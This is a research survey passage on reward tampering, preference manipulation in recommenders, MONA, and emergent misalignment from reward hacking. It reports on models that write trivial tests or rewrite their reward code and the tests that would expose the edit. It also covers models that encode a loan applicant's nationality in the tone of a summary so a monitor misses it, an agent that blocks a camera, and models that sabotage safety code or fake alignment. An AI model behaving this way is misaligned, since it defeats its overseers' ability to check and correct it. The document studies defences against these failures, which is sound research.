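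### Drift without an incentive

In the same experiment, Farquhar and colleagues ran a recommender that learned nothing and chose every topic at random. It had no objective and so no incentive, but its users' interests drifted too, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see.

The path-specific versions therefore removed only the part of the drift that came from selection. The rest comes from making any recommendations, and it grows as the recommender becomes more accurate, because an accurate recommender repeats its recommendations. The method worked as proved, but the system was still not safe because the delicate state, here the users' preferences, was not stable.

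Random and accurate recommendations probably change users' interests in different ways. Under the simulation's update rule, random topics raise every interest by about the same amount, which should pull users toward liking everything equally. Accurate recommendations should narrow their interests. The experiment measured the cosine distance between users' original and current interests. This gives the size of the change but not its direction, so readers can't tell which recommender left users with narrower tastes.

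As in the footpath example, Farquhar and colleagues didn't grade the outcomes, because they didn't claim to know which preferences are good for users. The result therefore shows that preferences can shift even when the agent has no incentive to shift them, but not how bad that is. The researchers also built the shift into the simulation, which leaves out the boredom that real people feel. Still, a designer can't assume that real preferences will stay fixed just because the training objective leaves them out, and a trial with random recommendations is a simple way to check for the problem before relying on the method.

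### Penalizing departures from a reference

One response is to estimate the drift before releasing a recommender and penalize it during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a neural network on 7,500 short histories of what simulated users saw and chose. The network learned to infer the users' unrecorded preferences and to predict how they would change under a new recommender.

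The researchers then had to decide which preference changes to allow. They treated large departures from either of two references as suspect, instead of trying to define good changes. The references, which they considered fairly safe, were the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop under random recommendations. Their training objective adds three scores for the chosen items, one based on the user's actual preferences at the time and one based on each reference. The table gives the totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

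| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with reference scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with reference scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that made their choices easier to predict. By users' original standards, the content they ended up consuming had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less, so a short horizon didn't prevent the shift here either.

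Adding the reference scores kept users much closer to both references. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but for the long-term recommender it is about 30 per cent. The improvement in the last two columns is also partly expected, since the recommender was trained to raise those quantities. Unlike a path-specific objective, this one still includes the score by actual preferences, so changing the user's tastes can still raise that score, though the reference scores outweigh the gain.

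The learned model of users ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated the worst one, which was trained without the reference scores. It predicted a combined score of 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A designer relying on the model would have noticed the problem but underestimated its severity.

### Which preferences should count

Every method described so far in this section needs a reference, either the preferences users had or those they would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that any choice of reference is right in general. They assume that the designer knows exactly how a user's preferences change, compare eight objectives for the system, and find a serious fault in each.

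The first example is Bob, who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist but would want more conspiracy content if he were one. A system scored by his preferences at each moment converts him, because the many good ratings that follow outweigh one bad rating. Scoring by his initial preferences prevents this if he starts out with ordinary views. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system tries to keep him one and pulls him back if he changes his mind. A simulated default handles that case better, because in the example Bob returns to ordinary views once the system leaves him alone.

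Two other examples count against using either initial or simulated preferences as the reference. In one, adapted from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and would be miserable if he succeeded. Without the system he would go on longing, so under both his initial and his simulated preferences the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, and his later misery does not affect the score.

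In the remaining example, a site can serve news or clickbait. Clickbait gets better ratings from users who still trust the site, but it destroys that trust. A system scored as if users' trust never changed always serves clickbait, because the score leaves out their disillusionment. If it were scored by users' real reactions over a long enough period, it would mostly serve news. Excluding effects that pass through a user's state of mind from the objective removes the system's incentive to manipulate that state, but also its incentive to take care of it.

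Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the system may act only if every version of the person that could result would rate its policy at least as highly as inaction. This protects Bob and Derek, but in many cases it permits only inaction. They conclude that designers must choose between very cautious systems and contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

They also define "incentive" more broadly, saying that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop compared with inaction, even as a side effect. By that definition, a path-specific recommender can still have an incentive to shift tastes. The disagreement is partly about what the word means. Designers can use the narrower definition to identify what a change of objective can remove, while the wider one is closer to what users would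 notice.

Defenders of a default can answer several of these objections. A default doesn't have to be the right set of preferences. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues defended their reference points as a region in which things shouldn't go too badly, while admitting that using them would penalize some harmless changes. In 2024, they still measured influence against inaction. They conceded that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and saw this as a reason for more caution.

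The designer can also hold fewer of the user's traits fixed in the score. The clickbait problem arises when trust is one of them. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender, loyalty remained part of the objective, so selection could still count against a network that drove its users away. Updating the default as the person changes also helps. If Bob gives up his conspiracy theories on his own, the system scores its plans by his new views and stops pulling him back. It would still feed his conspiracy theories for as long as he believed them.

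None of this helps Derek when the system decides whether to push him, because the score holds his preference fixed even though it will later change and he will oppose the plan. Defaults are easiest to defend when preferences change little while the system is in use, which is also when Farquhar and colleagues recommend freezing preferences. For an assistant that someone uses for ten years, the choice would be between the person's preferences at the start and those from a simulated decade without the assistant, and no experiment could check that simulation.

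## MONA: cutting the path through later steps in language-model training

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) combines myopic optimization with an overseer's approval of actions that look useful for the future. Sebastian Farquhar, first author of the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, published the method with colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA doesn't require the designer to name a part of the world to protect or decide how that part would have developed without the agent. Of the methods researchers have tested on language models, MONA is the most similar to decoupled approval.

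### Two sources of foresight

Where an ordinary agent maximizes its return, a MONA agent in state $s_i$ maximizes only

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects.

Both ordinary training and MONA can produce agents that act for the long term. In ordinary training, the optimizer reinforces whatever the agent tries that leads to more reward later, even if nobody understands why it works. MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead, so it reinforces a step taken for later benefit only if the overseer can see how the step would help.

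The change to the training code is small. The program collects episodes as usual, splits them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update.

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the method with a causal influence diagram. Their theorem states that an agent choosing action $a_i$ has a control incentive on the current state $s_i$ and the current rewards $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive on all of them. The proof applies the path criterion. In ordinary training, a path runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward:

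$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j$$

For a MONA agent, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ are utilities, and no arrow leads from a later state to either of them. The agent therefore has no incentives involving later states, which is the part of the theorem that matters for safety, as long as the approval doesn't depend on what happens later. The word "has" in the theorem is too strong for the remaining incentives, because the criterion shows only that they are possible.

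### Writing tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues address what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which a high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The term covers both gaming and tampering. In one of their experiments, a language model writes part of its own reward function, so the exploit is a form of tampering.

They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on 649 short Python problems. For each problem, the model first writes ten tests and then a program. Another copy of the model scores each test for validity and correctness, but its instructions don't mention how well the tests cover the problem. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

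The score for test quality adds at most 0.1 to the return, while passing all the tests adds 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that easier tests raise the share of tests the program passes from 60 to 100 per cent. Ordinary training without discounting then credits the test-writing step with an extra 0.4. The easier tests still get the same quality score because they are correct. MONA gives the test-writing step no credit for the program's score.

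After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already sorted. Its program returned the input unchanged, which made it eight characters shorter than one that sorts the list and saved 0.016 in length penalty. Later in training, the agent usually repeated a single test and returned a constant. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more observed reward, but the MONA agents' programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

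Both methods used the same feedback, including the scores for individual steps. Scoring each step therefore did not prevent the exploit when later rewards still counted toward earlier steps.

Ten trivial tests would also score well under MONA, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agents didn't write them. Filan (2025) raised this in an interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors. Lindner answered that MONA creates no pressure toward trivial tests, and that the scoring model probably gave broader tests higher scores even though it was told to assess only correctness. The team had not tried a scorer that assessed correctness alone. He thinks the scorer they used is more realistic, because a human reviewer would also find ten copies of one test odd. That seems reasonable, but part of the result may then depend on the overseer rating the first step of the exploit slightly lower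 than honest work.

### A loan summary that carries nationality

The second language-model experiment concerns hidden reasoning. The model reads a loan application and writes a summary that should not reveal the applicant's nationality. It then sees only the summary and accepts or rejects the application. A separate model penalizes any reference to nationality in the summary. The reward for the decision is +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

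The researchers built the data so that an agent could earn more reward by using nationality. They labelled applicants whose income exceeded their expenses "accept" and the rest "reject", then flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random. Finally, they made every "accept" applicant Welsh and every "reject" applicant English. An agent that uses only income and expenses is right 70 per cent of the time, so its best average reward is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. A higher average means that nationality has leaked through the summary.

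Ordinary training produced near-perfect decisions, while the average penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed the nationality in an application and kept the original label, the agent's reward fell sharply, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their score. The researchers ran each method five times.

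The ordinary agent conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably, though her income was only slightly above her expenses. When the researchers made the same applicant English, it warned that she had very little money to spare. Neither summary mentioned her nationality.

One run suggests that the penalty did not teach the agent to hide its reasoning. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the model was already disposed not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it explored.

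They also tested whether the exploit needed coordination between the two steps by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the frozen copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the exploit relied on how the model already read the summaries. Later the agent did better than the frozen copy, which suggests that the agent had learned to write and read a code of its own.

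This experiment is a weaker test of whether approval can supply foresight. The MONA agent earned no reward for making its summary useful, yet it still made good decisions. According to Lindner, the agent could simply repeat the relevant facts, because the applications held only five to ten of them and the summary had no length limit. In a longer task, an overseer who only checked for forbidden content would give the agent little guidance about what to include.

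### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues found it too hard to design long language-model tasks in which exploits would be easy to see, so they also used a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong. The agent has 50 steps to push a box into a hole on a four-by-four grid. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each of the two boxes it pushes in and loses 0.01 for every step. If it first pushes one box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole. The second box adds 1 and all 50 steps together subtract only 0.5, so blocking the camera increases the total reward whenever there is time for it. The designers want only one box in the hole, and their own measure subtracts 1 for the second.

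The researchers used the value function of the best policy under the designers' measure as the approval. This function gives the return that the policy would go on to earn from each state. An agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

They repeated the comparison with a neural-network policy trained by PPO. The rates below come from their released results files, as reported in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026).

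| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA might have worked only because approval steered the agent away from discovering the exploit. To check this, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the agent unlearned this behaviour and learned the intended one in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. But approval in this experiment came from someone who already knew the right solution, so the gridworld shows how MONA performs with a very good overseer.

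The researchers then made the overseer worse by adding random noise to its approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. With no approval, it also needed a longer horizon, but it blocked the camera less than with very noisy approval. These results fit the method's design, in which the short horizon removes the reason to set up the exploit and approval makes the agent competent.

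### The tampering that MONA still rewards

MONA and decoupled approval are both myopic, but they differ in which action receives the feedback.

| | Ordinary training | MONA | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action that the feedback trains | The taken action | The taken action | A separately drawn query action |
| Tampering that pays off at later steps | Reinforced | Not reinforced | Not reinforced |
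| Tampering that pays off within the step | Reinforced | Reinforced | Cancels on average if it shifts all feedback equally |
| Reward measured from the action's immediate result | Usable | Usable | Not directly usable, because nobody carries out the query action |

In the example with a good action, a bad action and a bonus of 10, a MONA agent that learned from approval alone would get an expected update of −2.25, the same as in ordinary approval training, and would learn to tamper. The myopic approval agents in REALab were close to MONA agents, and they still threw the registers they passed.

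In exchange, MONA is easier to apply. The overseer judges what the agent actually did, and the program can run the agent's code and count the tests it passes. Rohin Shah, MONA's senior author, suggests in the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' announcement that the overseer of a computer-using agent should also see the screen right after each action. This would prevent many simple mistakes, but it would also give the agent one more thing to manipulate within the step.

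Farquhar and colleagues accept the remaining incentive because they expect exploits within a single step to be easier to notice and less harmful. One action offers fewer ways to undermine an evaluation than a sequence does. A long plan can also take the agent into situations no human has experienced, where the overseer has little except the score to judge by. A single action can do only limited damage if the designer keeps steps small, and Farquhar and colleagues think single-step exploits are more likely to be useless than dangerous.

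These arguments are about likelihood, and the paper's coding task contains a counterexample to any stronger claim. Some agents wrote programs that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. MONA doesn't address this, because the exploit earns its reward in the same step. The length penalty discouraged the exploit, but only because somebody had thought of a suitable penalty.

A hypothetical case in the paper shows how easily an exploit can end up within a single step. An agent whose job is to make money using a computer starts sending ransomware, and a scanner checks its outgoing code. Farquhar and colleagues argue that ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, and that MONA would not, because compression wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer. This holds only if the scanner's verdict doesn't affect the reward for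 the step in which the agent compresses the code. If the agent compresses and sends the code in one step, and detection lowers that step's reward, compression raises the reward by avoiding detection, so MONA reinforces it too.

### How large a step should be

The theorem's guarantee concerns only later steps, so how much it covers depends on how the designer defines a step. In the coding task, writing the tests and writing the program are separate steps. If the designer treated them as one step with one score, MONA would reinforce easy tests just as ordinary training does.

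Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. In the interview with Filan, Lindner similarly recommends choosing the largest step in which the model can neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people can't reverse. For example, a company might judge a research agent's approach after an hour of work instead of judging its result after a day. To find the right length, the company would have to analyze what the model could do in that time and test how well the overseer performs. More capable models need shorter steps, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman model.

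Lindner also points out that ordinary training from human feedback is already close to MONA when it optimizes one response at a time, so MONA would not prevent the flattery that such training produces.

A designer can also keep the steps small but let the agent optimize over several of them, using approval only for what comes afterwards. In Camera Dropbox, a range of horizons was long enough for the task but too short for the exploit. This range widened when the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes. In a real system, the designer wouldn't know how many steps the worst exploit needs, so the horizon would have to be a cautious guess.

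Shortening an agent's horizon doesn't always make it safer or less capable. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91, the best possible return, while an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91. An agent may also take the first steps of a long exploit because they happen to look good in the short run, and then need only a short horizon to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to have removed an incentive, but don't claim that the agent will never carry out a long exploit.

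### Plans that the overseer can't foresee

MONA removes good strategies along with bad ones if the overseer can't tell why they would work. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake and later thought it brilliant. Ordinary training could find it because the reward, winning the game, is perfectly specified. An overseer who judged the move beforehand would probably not have approved of it.

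Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging than it looks. Commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it once they saw it, and Lee thought about it for a long time. Some of the opening moves that programs discovered are harder to judge, yet many make sense to a player who looks about ten moves ahead. He suggests training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would quantify the trade-off, which the existing experiments do not.

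Lindner expects MONA agents to surpass their overseers because judging an idea is often easier than having it. He says he often recognizes a good research proposal that he would not have thought of himself. The paper supports this with two proofs. If the approval is an expert's value function, a MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert, because at every step it picks the action the expert would value most. If the approval is the value function of an optimal policy, the agent is optimal.

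Both proofs measure performance by the reward the designers wrote down. When that reward is flawed, an optimal policy exploits the flaw, and approval based on that policy's value function rewards the exploit. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who perfectly estimated future observed reward would approve of blocking the camera. The proofs therefore show that MONA can be competitive, but with the approval that makes it fully competitive, it no longer protects against such exploits.

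In the published experiments, MONA earned less observed reward than ordinary training but did better by the designers' real standard. Farquhar and colleagues chose the tasks to make exploits easy to find, so the results don't show that MONA usually improves performance. They had tried more realistic settings, but training language models over several steps was too difficult when they began. They also dropped an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They had expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, but under both methods the agents settled on bidding up to their limits, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

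The ordinary agent will usually earn more measured reward than the MONA agent, since it is trained to maximize that reward. A company without a trustworthy held-out test would therefore think MONA had only made its model worse. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still find and fix those systems' exploits. They recommended it for cases where a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and does not trust a monitor to catch them all.

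### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could avoid having to predict a step's consequences by waiting to see what happens. Many automatic methods for scoring a model's intermediate steps do something similar by completing the task from each step and checking the result. Because these scores depend on what happens in later steps, they restore the path that MONA removes.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which decided on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. In the diagram, the arrows now run from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval, so the agent again gains by hiding nationality in its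 summary.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the safe end, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which excludes any plan they couldn't carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. Further along the range, the overseer might consult a prediction market or run the plan in a simulator. At the far end, the overseer plays out the whole episode and rewards the agent for the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

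The prediction market example shows that the danger exists even if nobody observes the outcome. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the price was high. In the interview, Filan makes the general point that MONA fails when the overseer foresees a plan's high score but not the trick behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score gives the plan no special approval, and one who sees both the score and the trick will reject it.

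Filan gives the example of an agent that hands its task to another optimizer, such as a company or a program. The overseer can check that the goal is right and expect good results, but can't predict what methods the optimizer will use. Lindner agrees that approving such a plan brings the outcome reward back into the approval. He doubts that overseers will often predict results well without foreseeing how they come about, but has no general method for preventing it.

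### Learned approval

There appears to be little independent follow-up work. The language-model experiments are hard to repeat exactly because they used proprietary training methods. By early 2025, most of the team had moved on to other projects. The gridworld code is public, and Heath used it for a small extension in 2026. He reran the version without neural networks and confirmed the PPO comparison from the released results, without repeating those training runs.

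Heath's new experiments replace the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour and another the probability that it belongs to the exploit. The approval is the first probability minus the second. In the best run with adjusted classifier probabilities, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval.

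The agent therefore failed in about 88 per cent of episodes. As Heath also points out, an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to exploit the camera. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the exploit back.

The design also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is overseeing an agent when the overseer can't recognize the exploit. MONA is meant for that case, but one of Heath's classifiers learned from labelled examples of the exploit, so the overseer could penalize it directly. A closer test would train the approval model without those labels.

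## Language models that acquire tampering or bias by other routes

Current-reward-function optimization, decoupled approval, path-specific objectives and MONA all stop training from rewarding certain kinds of influence, but a language model can still acquire unwanted behaviour in other ways. It may learn to exploit one task and carry the habit to another where nothing rewards it. Training may also reinforce an unwanted trait because the model's better answers happen to have it.

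### From flattery to rewriting the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained an Anthropic language model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways. An early task rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. The researchers then gave the model a task it had not seen in training, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

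The model edited this code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent), and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code for this purpose in 100,000 trials, and chance can't explain the difference. As *Alignment Tampering* points out, the edited files played no part in real training, so the model had never been rewarded for tampering with them.

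Retraining the model not to exploit the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Adding harmlessness training to the exploitable tasks did not prevent it either.

### Exploits in production coding tasks

In late 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported a stronger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught an Anthropic model about a few ways to fake a pass on coding tests, using either synthetic documents added to its earlier training or its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's production training.

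Once the model began exploiting the tests regularly, it also did worse on evaluations of unrelated misbehaviour. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, the model tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of trials. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to pretend to share its developers' aims. The synthetic documents alone had not raised misalignment, and models that had not learned the exploits did far better.

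Three mitigations worked. The first was preventing the exploits during training. The second was giving the model safety training in varied situations, because training on ordinary chats left it well behaved in conversation but still misaligned as an agent. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model then exploited them more than 99 per cent of the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

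Of the three, preventing the exploits is the closest to cutting a path, and its success suggests that a method such as decoupled approval could help if designers used it on the tasks where the habit starts. That would take a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large training run, describes 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks, made while increasingly capable agents were trying to maximize reward. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, and others closed leaks that revealed the answers.

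### Mixed results from other laboratories

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models. They compared models that learned exploits with models that had the same training but no exploits available. All four models learned to exploit the tests when their instructions described how, but broader misalignment varied a lot. In the runs that relied on synthetic documents alone, the highest average misalignment score was 12.8 per cent. Most of it came from one evaluation, in which the model framed a colleague for misconduct 65 per cent of the time. In two of the four models, the documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which makes it harder to conclude that the exploits caused it.

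Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Misalignment rose as the model learned to exploit its coding tests, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned the exploits. Teaching the same message in advance, with about 56,000 synthetic documents, did not work. The model spoke favorably of exploits after this training, but after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

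In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two other models on a wider variety of exploitable tasks without telling them about any exploits. The models showed almost no broader misalignment, even on the evaluations from the Anthropic study. But they attempted exploits more often than untrained models on new tasks, including a chess task where they could cheat. This narrower generalization matters more for reward tampering, because a model can carry a habit of interfering with tests from one task to another without becoming malicious.

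Some mitigations may also appear more effective than they are. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but to 22.3 per cent when it was instructed to format its answers like code. Inoculation prompting left similar hidden triggers, though fewer when the model trained on its own outputs or on data that included reasoning. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so the rates may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

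### How a habit spreads without reward

The policy-gradient update shows why cutting a path on one task can't prevent this spread. Suppose a model exploits a weak test by taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and receives feedback $d$. The update changes parameters that the model also uses in other situations. For a tampering action $b$ in a different situation $s'$, a small update changes the log-probability by approximately

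$$\alpha \, d \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The dot product measures how similarly the two actions depend on the parameters. If it is positive and the exploit earns positive feedback, tampering becomes more likely in $s'$, even though the model has never tampered there. In a table with separate entries for each situation, the dot product is zero, so rewarding the exploit doesn't affect tampering in $s'$. Neural networks share parameters across situations, so they can generalize both useful skills and bad behavior.

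Decoupled approval removes the tampering bonus from $d$, and MONA removes credit for rewards at later steps. Neither method controls the dot product, and a causal influence diagram doesn't show how training elsewhere might affect what a network does in $s'$.

A model may become more likely to use an exploit even if the exploit is never rewarded. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with one incorrect test, and instructions encouraging it to pass the tests by any means. They discarded every solution that exploited the tests and fine-tuned the model on 146 honest ones, but left the instructions out of the training examples. The model then exploited tests more often than before. When the training examples included the instructions, it did so less often.

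The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, takes this as evidence that training reinforces the thinking behind an answer as well as the answer. In two newer models that already exploited tests often, the same data reduced exploits, but ordinary training reduced them more. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why current frontier models exploit tests, since it depends on changing the instructions between collecting the data and training on it. They did not test whether the effect disappears when the reasoning is removed.

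### What cutting the path can still do

A defender of these designs can reply that they affect whether training reinforces a habit, so they can be useful even if they don't prevent it from appearing. Denison and colleagues found that a model edited its reward code in about 1.4 of every 1,000 attempts. If the edited code produced the reward for ordinary training, those rare attempts would earn high scores and training would make them more common. Under decoupled approval, if tampering raised the score for every query equally, the increase would cancel on average, and the supervisor's lower opinion of tampering would make it rarer. Similarly, in a small-scale experiment with MONA, an agent that started out blocking the camera unlearned the behaviour.

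This reply works only if the model tries the habit during training and the supervisor gives it a low score. Training can't correct a habit that first appears after deployment. It may also do too little to correct a very rare habit, because the expected policy-gradient update shrinks with the probability of the action. The designs can therefore stop corrupted feedback from reinforcing the tampering that produced it, but they can't guarantee that a trained model won't tamper.

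The success of inoculation prompting shows that changing the context in which a model learns an exploit can also help, even when the exploit is still rewarded. A developer could combine this technique with path-cutting, though no experiment described here has tested the combination.

### An unwanted trait in the better answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually compare a language model's answers in pairs. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained on the reward model's scores. A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not why. If the better answers also tend to have an unwanted trait, the reward model may learn to reward that trait as well as quality.

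*Alignment Tampering* studies this problem in a model deliberately trained to give good answers containing the word "AI" and poor answers without it, mainly on one kind of prompt. The researchers collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. In 41.2 per cent of pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12 per cent only the other answer did. With human judges, the figures were 36.1 and 1.3 per cent.

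The reward model favoured the word, although the judges did not. When two answers differed in little else, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model trained on its comparisons scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9 per cent of similar pairs.

The table shows how often answers contained the word, before and after several kinds of optimization. In best-of-16 sampling, the model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Direct preference optimization trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

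| Model and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization | 19% | 100% |
| Main model, best-of-16 sampling | 20% | 60% |
| Answers with the word only slightly better, best-of-16 | 11% | 33% |
| Answers with and without the word equally good, best-of-16 | – | No increase |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B, trained with a reward model built from the main model's comparisons | 10% | 21% |
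| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, trained the same way | 11% | 15% |

The row for equally good answers is the important control, because it shows that the effect comes from the link between the trait and quality. The same effect appeared with nine more worrying traits, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and a tendency to argue for the model's own preservation. Best-of-16 sampling amplified the word even when only 5 per cent of the comparisons in the preference dataset were skewed in this way.

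The remedies that reduced use of the word also limited how much the answers improved. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons largely suppressed the word by the fifth round, but the answers improved more slowly. Two reward-model designs meant to resist such errors kept the word to at most 59 and 67 per cent of answers, but the resulting models beat the original in only 64 and 70 per cent of comparisons. Models trained with a third design won more than 90 per cent of comparisons but used the word in every answer.

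The researchers built the link between trait and quality into the model, so the experiment shows the effect of such a link but not how common such links are. They say it is an open question whether these links occur naturally. "Tampering" is also a loose description of the result, because the judges correctly reported which answers were better and nothing suggests that the model was trying to influence them.

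### Why decoupling does not cancel this bias

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that corruption is additive and query-independent, meaning that it shifts feedback by the same amount whichever action the supervisor judges. The reward model's error violates that assumption. The following argument is inferred from the two papers and appears in neither.

Write the reward model's score for an answer $k$ as $q(k) + b(k)$, where $q$ is the answer's quality and $b$ is the extra score for the trait. In the decoupled update, the term for this error is

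$$\mathbb{E}[b(k) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

The corresponding term in the proof vanishes because the offset doesn't depend on the query action $k$. Here $b$ depends on $k$, so the term generally remains.

The measured scores give an idea of the size. For pairs of answers with similar content, the reward model gave an average of 5.84 to those with the word and 5.23 to those without it. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good answers of these kinds, with probability $p$ of choosing the one with the word. The expected update to the logit of $p$ is then

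$$p(1-p)(5.84 - 5.23) = 0.61\,p(1-p)$$

This is about 0.15 at even odds, but it should be zero. It favours the word at every value of $p$ between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, where tampering favoured its own query, decoupling still worked if the agent tampered rarely enough. There is no such safe range here, because the extra score is the same whether the model carries out the answer it asks about or a different one.

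MONA doesn't help either, because the answer receives its inflated score in the same step. If the reward model had already learned the error, freezing it would only preserve that error.

A more promising way to cut the path is to train the reward model on answers from other sources, so that the language model can't influence it. In a test close to this, four independent reward models all scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar. Best-of-N sampling still selected more answers containing the word, because the better answers usually contained it. Independent reward models therefore remove the false preference but leave the link between the trait and quality in the language model's own answers.

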